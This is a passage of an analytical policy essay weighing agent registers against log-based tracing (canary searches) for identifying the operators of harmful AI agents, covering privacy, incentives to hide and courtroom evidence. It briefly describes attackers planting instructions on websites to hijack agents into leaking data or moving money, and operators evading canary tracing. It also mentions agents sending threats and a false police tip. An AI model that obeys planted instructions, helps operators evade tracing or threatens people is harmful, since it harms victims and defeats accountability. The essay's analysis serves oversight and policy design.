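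Staged incidents could help measure how often registration and forensics each fail, and how often both fail together. Researchers could run harmless test agents against volunteers, with some agents registered, some on hosted models and some on the researchers' own machines. Investigators who did not know which were which would then try to find the operators, and the researchers would check their findings against the known answers.

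The test would not show how many real operators register or use hosted models, because the researchers would have chosen the mix themselves. To find out, auditors would have to visit a random sample of companies, count the agents on their systems, check how many were registered, and note where each agent's model ran. People who run agents at home would need a separate survey, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to answer it.

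## What each approach reveals about people who did no harm

A florist whose agent answers questions about opening hours will probably never come up in an investigation. A register would still hold the florist's name and some facts about the agent for as long as the agent ran. Tracing through provider logs would identify the florist only if a search produced a false match, but the provider would have to keep the customers' messages in case someone needed to search them.

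| Arrangement | Who learns something | What they learn | About whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Anyone | Names, contact details, facts about agents | Every registered operator | From registration onwards |
| Closed register | The registrar, and officials who look up an entry | The same details | Every operator (registrar); those looked up (officials) | At registration, then at each lookup |
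| Stored logs | The provider, and anyone who later obtains the logs | What people and agents wrote | Every customer, and the people they write about | Until the provider deletes them |
| Canary search | The provider's software, then staff who review matches | Whether a session contains the planted text, then what else it says | Every session in the time window, then the matches | After someone reports harm |

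Logs also contain information about people who have no dealings with the provider. The hosting company's record of the threats would probably include the name of Marta's school, so anyone who stole the record would learn where to find her.

### What a register gives away

A public entry reveals little about a company whose name and address are already in the company register, but it reveals more about someone who runs an agent from home. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could expose people to doxxing (the hostile publication of their personal details), hinder whistleblowing and discourage people from expressing new ideas. They conclude that tying agents to legal identities may not be appropriate in every application.

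If an agent shows the same ID everywhere, services can match their records on it, even with no name attached. If one person's agent books a clinic appointment, renews a party membership and orders groceries, the three services could together build a profile of that person. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. They add that businesses and political campaigns could then try to influence the agent itself, for instance by feeding it prompts that favour their products or candidates. Services might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some of them away.

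The issuer of the IDs may keep a database that links each ID to an account. Thieves could steal that database, or a government could force the issuer to reveal who was using a particular system. A register that covered every operator in a country would put all their names in one place.

IDs can also help attackers choose their victims. Chan and colleagues describe how attackers could use a leaked activity log to learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites they often visit. The attackers could then plant malicious instructions on one of those websites for the agents to read. A hijacked agent might hand over its user's private information or transfer money.

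A register that lets a regulator warn everyone who uses a faulty model would also let an attacker find the users who have not yet replaced it. Chan and colleagues describe such attacks as a risk but report none that relied on an ID. Without a register, attackers can still find targets by scanning the internet for exposed models, but a scan does not show whose agent can make payments.

### South Korea's real-name rule

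South Korea tried something close to universal registration for people who post online. From 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to comment. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), the rule covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day but exempted Facebook and Twitter. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) explains that websites also had to store the identity data so that investigators could ask for it.

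Legislators from both main parties wanted to curb libel, false rumours and abuse, after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. But stored identities could be stolen. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular Korean services.

On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. According to the case summary in CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*, the judges accepted that preventing illegal posts was a legitimate aim, but found that the state had less restrictive ways to pursue it and that the rule covered too many people. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports the judges' concern that people were keeping quiet for fear of punishment.

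According to *South Korean Constitutional Court declares Internet "Real Name Policy as Unconstitutional"*, the court also wanted a clear public benefit to justify the rule's restriction of speech. It found that illegal posts had not fallen sharply and that users had moved to foreign sites, which put Korean websites at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

A register of agents would not necessarily fail the same test. The Korean rule applied to human speech, and a debt-collection agent has no political opinions to suppress. The court's reasoning applies more closely where an agent posts on a person's behalf, or where a law makes millions of harmless operators register without evidence that registration reduces harm. A narrower duty to register may be upheld. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the same court later upheld,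 by five votes to four, real-name checks on message boards run by public institutions.

### Domain owners after the GDPR

The internet's register of domain owners began as public and later became mostly closed. Until May 2018, anyone could look up a domain name through a service called WHOIS and often find the owner's name, postal address, email address and phone number. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, required the companies that sell them to publish these details.

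European data protection authorities objected because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a specific, lawful purpose for using personal data, and they did not think ICANN had shown why everyone needed to see a private person's address. Police and trademark owners found the data useful, but the authorities told ICANN not to treat other people's purposes as its own. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, ICANN let sellers hide most personal details and told them to give access to people with a legitimate interest.

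A dispute that month concerned how much the sellers should collect. EPAG, a German seller, stopped asking for separate administrative and technical contacts, and ICANN went to court in Bonn to make it continue. The court refused because owners had always been free to name themselves as all three contacts, and the judges did not see why the extra names were necessary.

The change made investigators' work harder. A fraudster might register 200 domains under a false name but with one email address. Before 2018, an investigator who found one of these domains could search for that address and find the other 199. Afterwards, the investigator had to ask the sellers for data, often one domain at a time. In a 2021 survey by two industry bodies, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and M3AAWG, most respondents said the restrictions impeded their investigations. The respondents had relied on the data, so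 the survey is good evidence that they lost a useful tool, but it does not show how much crime went unsolved as a result.

Some of that loss was avoidable. The GDPR does not protect information about companies as such, but ICANN let sellers hide it too. A later EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires them to publish data that isn't personal and to answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. An agent register could follow the same pattern, publishing the debt-collection firm's entry but not a private person's. It would also need to let investigators ask which other agents belong to the same hidden owner.

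### Searching everyone to find one person

A canary search runs inside the provider, but the software still examines every session active in the time window. American police already make similar searches using reverse warrants, in which they start with a clue and look through many people's records for a suspect. They use a geofence warrant to ask a company which phones were near a place at a certain time, and a keyword warrant to ask who typed a particular phrase into a search engine.

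The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, and police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building during one hour. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie.

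Justice Jackson's separate opinion says the officers initially asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. It adds that the data on three others among the nine showed journeys to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that when police obtain such location records, they carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count, and that users gave up their privacy by sharing their location with Google. The majority rejected both arguments and sent the question of whether this warrant was valid back to the appeals court. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether any geofence warrant can be valid.

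Lower courts disagree about whether to judge a reverse search by the records a company examines or by those it hands over. Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) compares the main cases:

| Case | Type of search | Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| *Smith*, federal appeals court, 2024 | Geofence | Unlawful, because Google had to look through 592 million accounts without a suspect |
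| *Seymour*, Colorado, 2023 | Keyword | The size of the database did not make the warrant invalid, because the search terms filtered the results |
| *Kurtz*, Pennsylvania | Keyword | In the lead opinion, ordinary web searches carry no expectation of privacy, so the challenge to the warrant failed |

In *Kurtz*, police investigating a rape asked Google who had searched for the victim's address in the week around the crime, and the answer led them to the attacker. Owens (2026), in *When Queries Become Clues*, disagrees with the lead opinion on privacy, because search histories reveal so much about people's lives. But he thinks a keyword warrant can be lawful if it is limited to specific times, places and terms. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether *Chatrie* applies to keyword searches.

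No American court seems to have ruled on a canary search. Under the reasoning in *Smith*, it might be unlawful because the provider examines thousands of sessions of people nobody suspects. Under *Seymour*, the planted text might narrow the search enough. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a request from a messaging service's own abuse team might not need a warrant. Other privacy laws could still limit what the provider may disclose.

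A search for a random code should affect fewer innocent people than a geofence does. The police's geofence covered anyone near the credit union, whereas a session will contain an invented case number only if somebody put it there. A search for writing habits is closer to a geofence, because unrelated people can match by chance. In both kinds of search, reviewers who open a matching session may read about an illness or a divorce, which phone locations could at most suggest.

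Geofence warrants also show how quickly a special measure can become routine. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police have used them to investigate homicides, but also stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows.

### The ChatGPT logs

Logs kept for one purpose can become evidence in an unrelated dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

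In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search them itself and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs, but Wang rejected the offer and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Conversations that don't involve the plaintiffs could also matter, because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair use.

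Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the material. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

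The users whose conversations the publishers received were not parties to the case. Removing account details does not fully protect them, because people often mention their own names, employers and illnesses in what they type.

OpenAI's proposal resembles the main privacy safeguard in a canary search, where the provider searches its own logs and releases only the matches. The court rejected the proposal, which shows that a provider cannot guarantee this safeguard once the logs exist. But the publishers had an unusually strong reason to request unrelated conversations, because they were suing over ChatGPT's general behaviour. A victim trying to identify one agent would have much less reason to request them.

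More demands for AI tools' records of people's questions and reasoning seem likely. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) calls these records natural targets for reverse warrants. Registers face a similar risk because a tax office or an immigration service might want the names in them, but a register entry doesn't include anyone's conversations.

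### How safeguards change the comparison

The best defence of registers is that they can reveal very little and do so openly. The florist knows what is in the entry, can correct it and can object to the law that requires it, whereas someone whose conversation a provider has searched will probably never know about the search.

Defenders of tracing can reply that the search adds little to what providers already do. Many providers automatically check the text that passes through their models for misuse. Searching for an invented case number is one more check, which takes moments and produces results about almost nobody except the suspect. This argument is persuasive if the provider would have kept the text anyway. It is much weaker if the provider normally deletes everything immediately, because tracing would then require storing private conversations that could be stolen or obtained by court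 order.

Narrower time windows reduce the number of people searched, but only up to a point. If λ sessions start each minute, each lasts d minutes on average and the window is w minutes long, the provider has to examine about

N = λ(w + d)

sessions, because those already running when the window opens count too. Suppose sessions last 20 minutes on average and a four-minute window covers 10,000 of them. A whole day would cover about 608,000, so the short window spares nearly everyone. But cutting it from four minutes to one would still leave 8,750. The provider could do better by checking only text that first entered a session during the window, and ignoring what was there before.

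Independent checks on requests matter for both approaches. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, limit how many each can make, and record them for audit. In *Chatrie*, the warrant did not specify how officers should narrow their list, so the privacy of the 19 users depended on Google's willingness to argue. For a canary search, a judge could instead set limits before anyone sees the results, including the time window, the number of habits needed for a match and the number of sessions that reviewers may open. A closed register could record every lookup and the reason for it, but a public register can't, because anyone can copy it and search the copy in private.

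The surest way for a company to protect people's data is not to hold it. Google moved its users' location histories onto their own devices in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. An AI provider that deletes text after 30 days exposes less than one that keeps it for a year, though the ChatGPT case shows that a court can suspend deletion. Searching for writing habits may also create a new record, because Chocron and colleagues propose that providers briefly store the data the detectors need. A register could delete a person's entry a fixed time after their agent stops running, but investigators would then be unable to trace some older incidents.

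Notifying the people searched is the hardest safeguard to add to tracing. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps a request secret from the operator, since a warned suspect could switch off the agent. That is a reason to delay notice, but the provider could still tell innocent customers after the investigation. Writing to all 10,000 people whose sessions the software scanned would alarm many of them for little benefit. It would make more sense to notify the twenty or so whose conversations a reviewer opened by mistake, and to publish how many searches each authority requested and how many sessions they covered.

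With all these protections, searching existing logs for a random code would probably intrude less on innocent people than a public register of everyone who runs an agent. A closed register limited to businesses whose agents contact strangers would probably intrude less than requiring every provider to store every conversation.

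## Whom each approach gives a reason to hide

Registering makes an operator easier to trace, and therefore easier to sue or prosecute. This gives a fraudster a much stronger reason to avoid registering than it gives a florist who expects no trouble.

A simple model shows how each would decide. Let c be the cost of registering, p the chance that the operator's agent causes serious harm, and L the amount the operator has to pay if investigators trace that harm. Investigators trace a registered operator with probability q₁ and an unregistered one with probability q₀. F is the expected penalty for not registering, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The operator registers if

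c + p × L × (q₁ − q₀) < F

Suppose registering costs 50, liability is 100,000, the chance of tracing is 0.9 with registration and 0.3 without it, and F is 200. For a careful operator with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, registering adds 60 in expected liability to the initial 50. The total of 110 is less than F, so the operator registers. An operator who is certain to cause harm would face a total of 60,050 and so does not register. Under these numbers, operators register if their chance of causing harm is below 0.25%.

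If 990 careful operators register and 10 who are certain to cause harm do not, the register will list 99% of operators. But the careful operators will cause about one incident in total and the other 10 will cause one each, so only about 9% of incidents will come from registered operators.

Real operators decide whether to register based on the risk they believe their agents pose, so a register can catch operators who are careless without knowing it. The debt-collection firm presumably expected its agent to send polite reminders, so it would have put its chance of causing harm close to zero and registered. Registration may also make such operators more careful, since a registered operator can expect to pay an average of 90,000 for each harm and an unregistered one only 30,000.

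The table changes one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Operators register if their chance of causing harm is below |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.25% |
| Liability doubles to 200,000 | 0.125% |
| Investigators trace 80% of unregistered operators | 1.5% |
| Registered operators pay only 40% of the liability | 2.5% |
| The expected penalty rises to 2,000 | 3.25% |
| Unregistered operators also lose services worth 5,000 to them | 8.6% |

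Heavier liability for harm, on its own, leads more operators to stay off the register. Better after-the-fact tracing has the opposite effect, because operators then gain less by hiding.

### SIM cards

By January 2020, 155 countries had laws requiring people to prove their identity before using a prepaid SIM card, according to Privacy International's *SIM card registration*. Governments usually justify these laws as a way to fight crime, but GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that they directly reduce it. GSMA has an interest in that conclusion because it represents mobile operators, which have to carry out the checks. *Missed Connections*, a law review article, also found no such evidence and cites case studies that suggest the opposite effect.

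Crime rates change for many reasons, so a register could help police solve particular cases without visibly changing the national figures. There is more direct evidence from Mexico, which introduced a register in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes concerned (GSMA, quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*).

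Mexico is now trying again, this time cutting off unregistered lines. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered* reported in June 2026 that, days before the original deadline, people had registered fewer than half of the country's 140 million or more lines. The government then spread the cut-offs from mid-August to late December. President Claudia Sheinbaum defended the cut-offs by saying that more than 80% of extortion threats come by phone, according to El Sur Acapulco's *Defienden suspensión de líneas; 80% de extorsiones son telefónicas* (2026).

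The threat got most people to register. In November the register passed 100 million lines, or 83.5% of the total (Periódico Zócalo's *Registro de líneas celulares supera los 100 millones en México* (2026)), and by 5 December it had 107.8 million (Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026)). The November percentage implies a total of only about 120 million lines, so it isn't directly comparable with June's. The country lost 7.6 million lines in the first nine months of the year (El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026)). Nobody seems to have published evidence yet on whether extortion has fallen.

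The Philippines began compulsory registration in December 2022. About a month later, a minister said that spam texts had "significantly dropped", but gave no figures (*DICT says SIM card sales dropped due to SIM Card Registration law*). In April 2023, the authorities arrested two people for allegedly selling SIM cards already registered under fictitious names. Rappler reports that the cards cost 1,500 to 2,500 pesos each, or roughly $27 to $45. TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security* reports that in Singapore a man went to jail for selling more than 66,000 illegal SIM cards.

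The choice model leaves out this third option, registering under someone else's name. A fraudster who would face 60,000 in added liability under his own name has a reason to pay $45 to use someone else's. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* lists an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards among the risks of mandatory SIM registration.

Agents, like SIM cards, are cheap, numerous and mostly harmless. But every phone call needs a network, so the few licensed companies that run the networks can disconnect an unregistered line. Nobody can cut off an agent from a model on its owner's computer in this way. A SIM register also starts from information the victim has. Marta knows the number used to threaten her, so a register of phone numbers would probably help her more than a register of agents.

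### Maryland's cartridge cases

From 2000, Maryland required gun makers to supply a test-fired cartridge case with every handgun sold in the state. Guns leave marks on the cases they eject, and police hoped to match cases from crime scenes to those in the collection. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Public Safety* (2015) reports that the state had stored 304,548 cases and found 26 matches, a rate of 0.0085%. The rate for Maryland's DNA database was 1.8%.

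The state gave up on the collection in 2015. Cox writes in *Md. ends gun ‘fingerprint’ database after 15 failed years* that the system "never solved a single case", which is a little too harsh. State police told NBC Washington that the database had helped with about two dozen prosecutions, though it had never led investigators directly to a gun used in a crime. In one murder trial, prosecutors used it to connect the defendant to the scene.

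The match rate is also an unfair measure. Most handguns are never involved in a crime, so a complete list of them would have a low match rate even if the technology worked perfectly. The federal ballistics database is closer to after-the-fact tracing, because it accepts only cartridge cases connected with crimes or confiscated weapons. The Marshall Project's *This Machine Could Prevent Gun Violence If Only Cops Used It* (2016) describes how the database linked four guns from a triple homicide to other shootings, which led investigators to an important witness.

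Maryland's failure is weak evidence about hiding, because gun makers supplied the cartridge cases, which left buyers with no decision to make, and the main problem was technical. The state stopped making digital images of the cases in 2007 because the system didn't work as designed. The law still required gun makers to send them, and more than half the collection arrived from 2010 onwards. Matching marks on metal is also much harder than looking up an agent ID.

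Two of the scheme's other weaknesses could easily recur with agents. It collected records about many harmless objects to find a few dangerous ones. The database also did not record who had bought each gun, so police could identify a weapon from a match but still had to find its owner, much as they would still have to find the operator after matching a model fingerprint.

### Drones that identify themselves

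American drone rules are the closest parallel to agent IDs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position, and the position of the control station or take-off point. Ordinary phones can pick up this signal, called Remote ID, but only the FAA and authorised officials can look up the owner.

Compliance is patchy. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, gives the agency's figures for April 2025:

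| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID equipment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50.0% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 30.5% |

These are counts of registrations, so the share of flights that broadcast an ID could be higher or lower. They also leave out anyone who never registered a drone.

Fear of liability probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because for a long time the Remote ID signal rarely helped anyone find a pilot. *Drones* (2024), by the federal audit office GAO, found that the local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA did not show GAO a finished tool for looking up drones until January 2026. Many owners may also not know the rules. Rupprecht Law's *Remote ID compliance research*, a drone lawyer's own count, found that 61.83% of registered aircraft from four manufacturers appeared not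 to comply, and attributes much of this to ignorance. The choice model assumes that operators know about the register and have weighed the consequences, but neither will be true of many florists.

Penalties have mostly been for dangerous flying. The FAA's published examples for 2025 include a $14,790 fine for flying near a stadium during the Super Bowl and a suspended licence for a pilot whose drone got tangled with a paraglider. In January 2026 the agency made enforcement compulsory whenever a drone endangers the public, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*. In the model, such a policy raises L and leaves F unchanged. It should discourage dangerous flights, but it also gives pilots who still make them a stronger reason not to broadcast an ID.

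People can see a drone that isn't broadcasting, and its pilot is usually nearby. An agent that doesn't identify itself is harder to notice because websites receive anonymous requests all day, and its operator could be on another continent.

### What tracing does to operators

Provider logs cover everyone who uses a hosted model, including people who fail to register because they have never heard of tracing or don't bother. This is a considerable advantage, given the drone figures.

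Operators who expect to cause harm still have a reason to leave hosted models. Suppose investigators can trace 60% of operators who use hosted models and 10% of those who run their own, and that switching costs 5,000 in equipment, work and weaker performance. If liability is 100,000, switching lowers expected liability by 50 for the careful operator and by 50,000 for the one certain to cause harm. Anyone whose chance of causing harm is above 10% would switch. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones the most dangerous operators would leave first, as they do under a register.

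Some operators will stay and try to be less visible. MJ Rathbun's operator had divided the agent's work among several providers. Hiding has a drawback here too, since Chocron and colleagues found that their test agents performed worse when the operator tried to keep canaries from reaching the model.

### What tracing does to providers

Tracing works only if providers keep records and search them, but providers have several reasons to limit both. Storage costs money, thieves and courts can obtain whatever a company stores, and many business customers want their text deleted. Searching logs on a victim's behalf takes staff time and may lose the provider a paying customer.

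The logs may also show that the provider itself was at fault, which gives it a reason not to examine them. Anthropic was criticised for being slow when it disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, whereas a company that never checked its logs would have had nothing to disclose.

Providers have a reason to investigate because they want to stop people from misusing their models. Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who disliked it. But a provider's interest in stopping misuse ends once it has closed the account, while the victim still wants to know who was responsible.

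A law that punished providers for failing to answer tracing requests could make matters worse if it let them choose how long to keep text, because the easiest way to comply would be to delete everything immediately. A minimum retention period would remove that incentive, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy of people uninvolved in any incident. Authorities could also pay for searches so that providers wouldn't lose money by helping.

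### Borrowed names and stolen accounts

Both approaches make other people's identities more valuable. A stolen credential gives its new holder access to services that turn away unregistered agents, and it leads investigators who search provider logs to someone else.

Suppose investigators correctly trace 100 incidents to accounts, and 30 of the incidents were deliberate. If 3 of those 30 operators used stolen accounts, the account's owner is the wrong person in 3% of cases. If stricter checks lead 15 of the 30 to use stolen accounts, the figure rises to 15%. Five times as many innocent people would then have to explain themselves, even though investigators traced incidents to accounts just as accurately as before.

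A hijacked agent causes a similar problem. Chocron and colleagues write that the operator's account remains responsible for the session, although the outsider who planted the instructions is the immediate cause of the incident. If the account's owner turns out not to be at fault, suspending the account for a day while someone checks is a much smaller mistake than publishing the owner's name.

If owners are never liable for what a thief does with their credentials, they have little reason to guard them, and a guilty operator can claim that theirs were stolen. If owners are always liable, they may prefer not to report a theft. Many countries limit a customer's losses from a stolen bank card if the customer reports the theft promptly, and the same rule would suit agent credentials. An early report would also be more believable than one made after the police arrive.

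### Refusing service to unregistered agents

Supporters of registration can answer that the penalty for hiding should be larger. In the table, taking away services worth 5,000 moves the dividing line from 0.25% to 8.6%, further than any other change. Mexico's rush to register suggests that people respond this way in practice. Arbel and colleagues would instead reward registration by letting only AIs that act for a registered A-corp own property and make contracts in its name.

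An operator who is certain to cause harm would register honestly only if they would otherwise lose services worth nearly 60,000. Some frauds that depend on a bank or a large platform might be worth that much. But the threat of being refused service would give these operators at least as strong a reason to register under a false name as under a true one, so refusing service can work only as well as the registrar's identity checks.

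Refusal also hurts people with nothing to hide. Privacy International notes that some of the poorest people cannot register a SIM card because they have no identity documents, and that undocumented migrants can have the same difficulty. In the model, registering is effectively impossible for them, whatever risk they pose. Requiring a company number to register an agent would exclude hobbyists in the same way. Slowing unregistered agents down, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would hurt these people less, but it would also put less pressure on everyone else to register.

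### Will stronger hosted models keep operators in?

Supporters of tracing reply that operators who leave hosted models lose access to the best ones. One of the lone attackers Chocron and colleagues mention used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to break into several Mexican government bodies.

How long this will last depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. The wide gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 dates from mid-2026. Later that year, GLM-5.3-Flash did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Luo and colleagues' tests of one narrow task, finding the faulty step in a failed run. GLM-5.3-Flash is from the same family as the open-weight model that Hugging Face's responders used. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still behind the best hosted ones overall, but only by months.

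Open-weight models lag hosted models by months, which doesn't protect much for long. If only hosted models are capable enough to carry out a certain fraud today, open-weight models will probably be able to do it next year, even if hosted models have improved further by then. For some time, open-weight models have been capable enough to run an agent that sends threatening texts.

Break-ins may be different, because defenders improve too. If companies use the newest hosted models to repair weaknesses in their systems, an attacker with last year's model may find few left to exploit, and the lead of hosted models will still matter. Marta has no such defence, and schoolteachers like her will be just as easy to frighten next year. The second reply is therefore strongest for attacks on well-defended organisations and very weak for fraud and harassment aimed at individuals.

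Leaving will still take some effort, since Chocron and colleagues point to the cost and engineering work of running a model oneself.

### Protecting those who report themselves

Operators and companies often know about an incident before anyone else. The law can give them a reason to report it by reducing the penalty for those who do.

Suppose a review of a provider's logs costs 1,000 and has a 2% chance of uncovering an incident that would cost the provider 1 million if it became known. Looking and reporting costs 21,000 on average. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the incident anyway, not looking costs 6,000 on average, so the provider doesn't look. Now suppose that providers that report themselves pay only a fifth as much. Looking and reporting would then cost 5,000, which is less than not looking. A provider that found an incident would also do better to report it and pay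 200,000 than to conceal it at an expected cost of 300,000.

Halving the penalty for reporting an incident would not be enough, because concealing it would still carry a lower expected penalty. It would be enough if outsiders had a 60% chance of discovering the incident. As outsiders get better at tracing incidents, the law can encourage reporting with less leniency.

American pilots have long been able to report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days and usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation.

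A similar rule for AI agents would need limits. Leniency should apply only to reports made before an investigator asks, or companies would wait to see whether one did. It should reduce fines but not compensation, since otherwise Marta would receive less because the firm reported itself. Much of what a company fears is lawsuits and lost customers, which no regulator can reduce, so a promise of lower fines may persuade fewer companies than the arithmetic suggests.

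If registered operators paid a third of the normal liability, registering would add only the fee of 50 to their expected costs, and even an operator certain to cause harm would register. But few people would accept that reduction for someone who causes harm deliberately, such as a fraudster. If the law reduces liability only for accidents, the debt-collection firm will register, but the fraudster will still have the same reasons to hide.

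An offer of anonymity may sometimes do more than a reduced penalty to persuade an operator to come forward. Scott Shambaugh's offer may have helped persuade MJ Rathbun's operator to do so, but the operator's anonymity left Shambaugh with nobody he could hold responsible.

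## What courts and regulators can use

A victim who learns an operator's name, whether from a register, a log search or a confession, can still lose in court. A jury acquitted Steve Kramer over the New Hampshire robocall even though it knew he had arranged the calls.

A claimant usually has to identify whom to sue, and show that this party's system did the act and that the party's conduct caused the harm. The evidence for each point must be reliable enough for a court to consider. Sardianos and colleagues criticize current practice for mixing up what happened, what caused it and who must answer for it, although each question has its own standard of evidence.

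| What Marta must show | What a register entry offers | What tracing offers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to sue | The firm's name, if the entry is right | An account, and whatever name the account holder gave |
| That the firm's agent wrote to her | Nothing, unless the messages carried a signed ID | The session that produced the threats |
| That the firm's conduct caused the harm | At most, a promise to supervise the agent | The employee's instruction and what the agent did next |
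| That the evidence is reliable | An official record, which may be out of date | Logs and expert findings that the firm can challenge |

A regulator may need to prove less, because if the law requires a company to register an agent or keep logs, the regulator can penalise a failure to do so without proving that anyone suffered. The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information about their safety practices and fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The office sent its first requests about three weeks after gaining these powers. Unlike Marta, it already knew which companies to write to.

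### What a register entry proves

British vehicle law uses a register to trace drivers the police can't identify. If a camera photographs a speeding car, the police write to its registered keeper, who must tell them who was driving. A keeper who doesn't answer commits a separate offence, unless they did not know who the driver was and could not reasonably have found out.

Private parking companies in England and Wales can recover an unpaid charge from the car's keeper if they follow the required procedure and still don't know who was driving. The law presumes that the person on the vehicle register was the keeper and that the car wasn't stolen, and that person has to prove otherwise.

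Legislators could require an agent's registered operator to say who was running it, or make the operator pay regardless. The first rule would suit criminal threats, where the state wants to punish the right person. The second would suit small losses, where arguing about fault could cost more than the claim. Without such a law, a registry entry is only evidence that somebody gave the registrar the operator's name on a certain date. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an A-corp's human owners could be held responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so their liability would not be automatic.

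Registration records do not show that the listed agent did the act. An agent's signature on a request helps connect the agent to that request, much as a photograph in a speeding case connects the car to the place. An unsigned ID is closer to an unverified report of which agent was involved.

Suppose a threatening message did carry a valid signature from the debt-collection firm's agent. A court would probably expect the firm to explain it. These are some of the answers the firm might give:

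| The firm's answer | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It had sold the agent | A contract, and a notice to the registrar before the threats | The firm was still paying for the agent's model |
| Somebody had stolen its key | A theft report made before the threats, or signatures from an unfamiliar server | The same session also did the firm's ordinary work |
| Somebody had hijacked the agent | Planted commands in the session | An employee's instruction that explains the threats |

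Most of this evidence comes from logs and payment records, so resolving a dispute about a register entry soon requires after-the-fact tracing. The law can still decide who loses if the records are missing. If the firm remains responsible until it tells the registrar about a sale, it has good reason to keep its entry up to date. The rule should be milder for stolen keys, as it is for stolen bank cards.

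### Getting forensic findings into court

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case, judges can also ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single answer is decisive. The EU has no equivalent rule for these cases, and Sardianos and colleagues note that admissibility there depends on national law.

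A search for an exact-text canary should pass fairly easily. An expert can explain how the abuse team invented the case number, and the judge can read it in the session. A search for writing habits is harder to defend. Its published error rates come from a laboratory, and the firm's lawyer would question whether they hold for a commercial service. The hosting company could prepare an answer by first running the search on its own traffic, with test conversations mixed in. Programs that pick out the faulty agent in a team would be harder still, because they are often wrong.

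Rule 702 applies only to witnesses. A technician at the hosting company might run the habit detector and print the result without knowing how the detector works. The federal judiciary's evidence committee worries that a party could avoid the reliability test this way, its chair writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output itself when no expert presents it.

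The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others feared that the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

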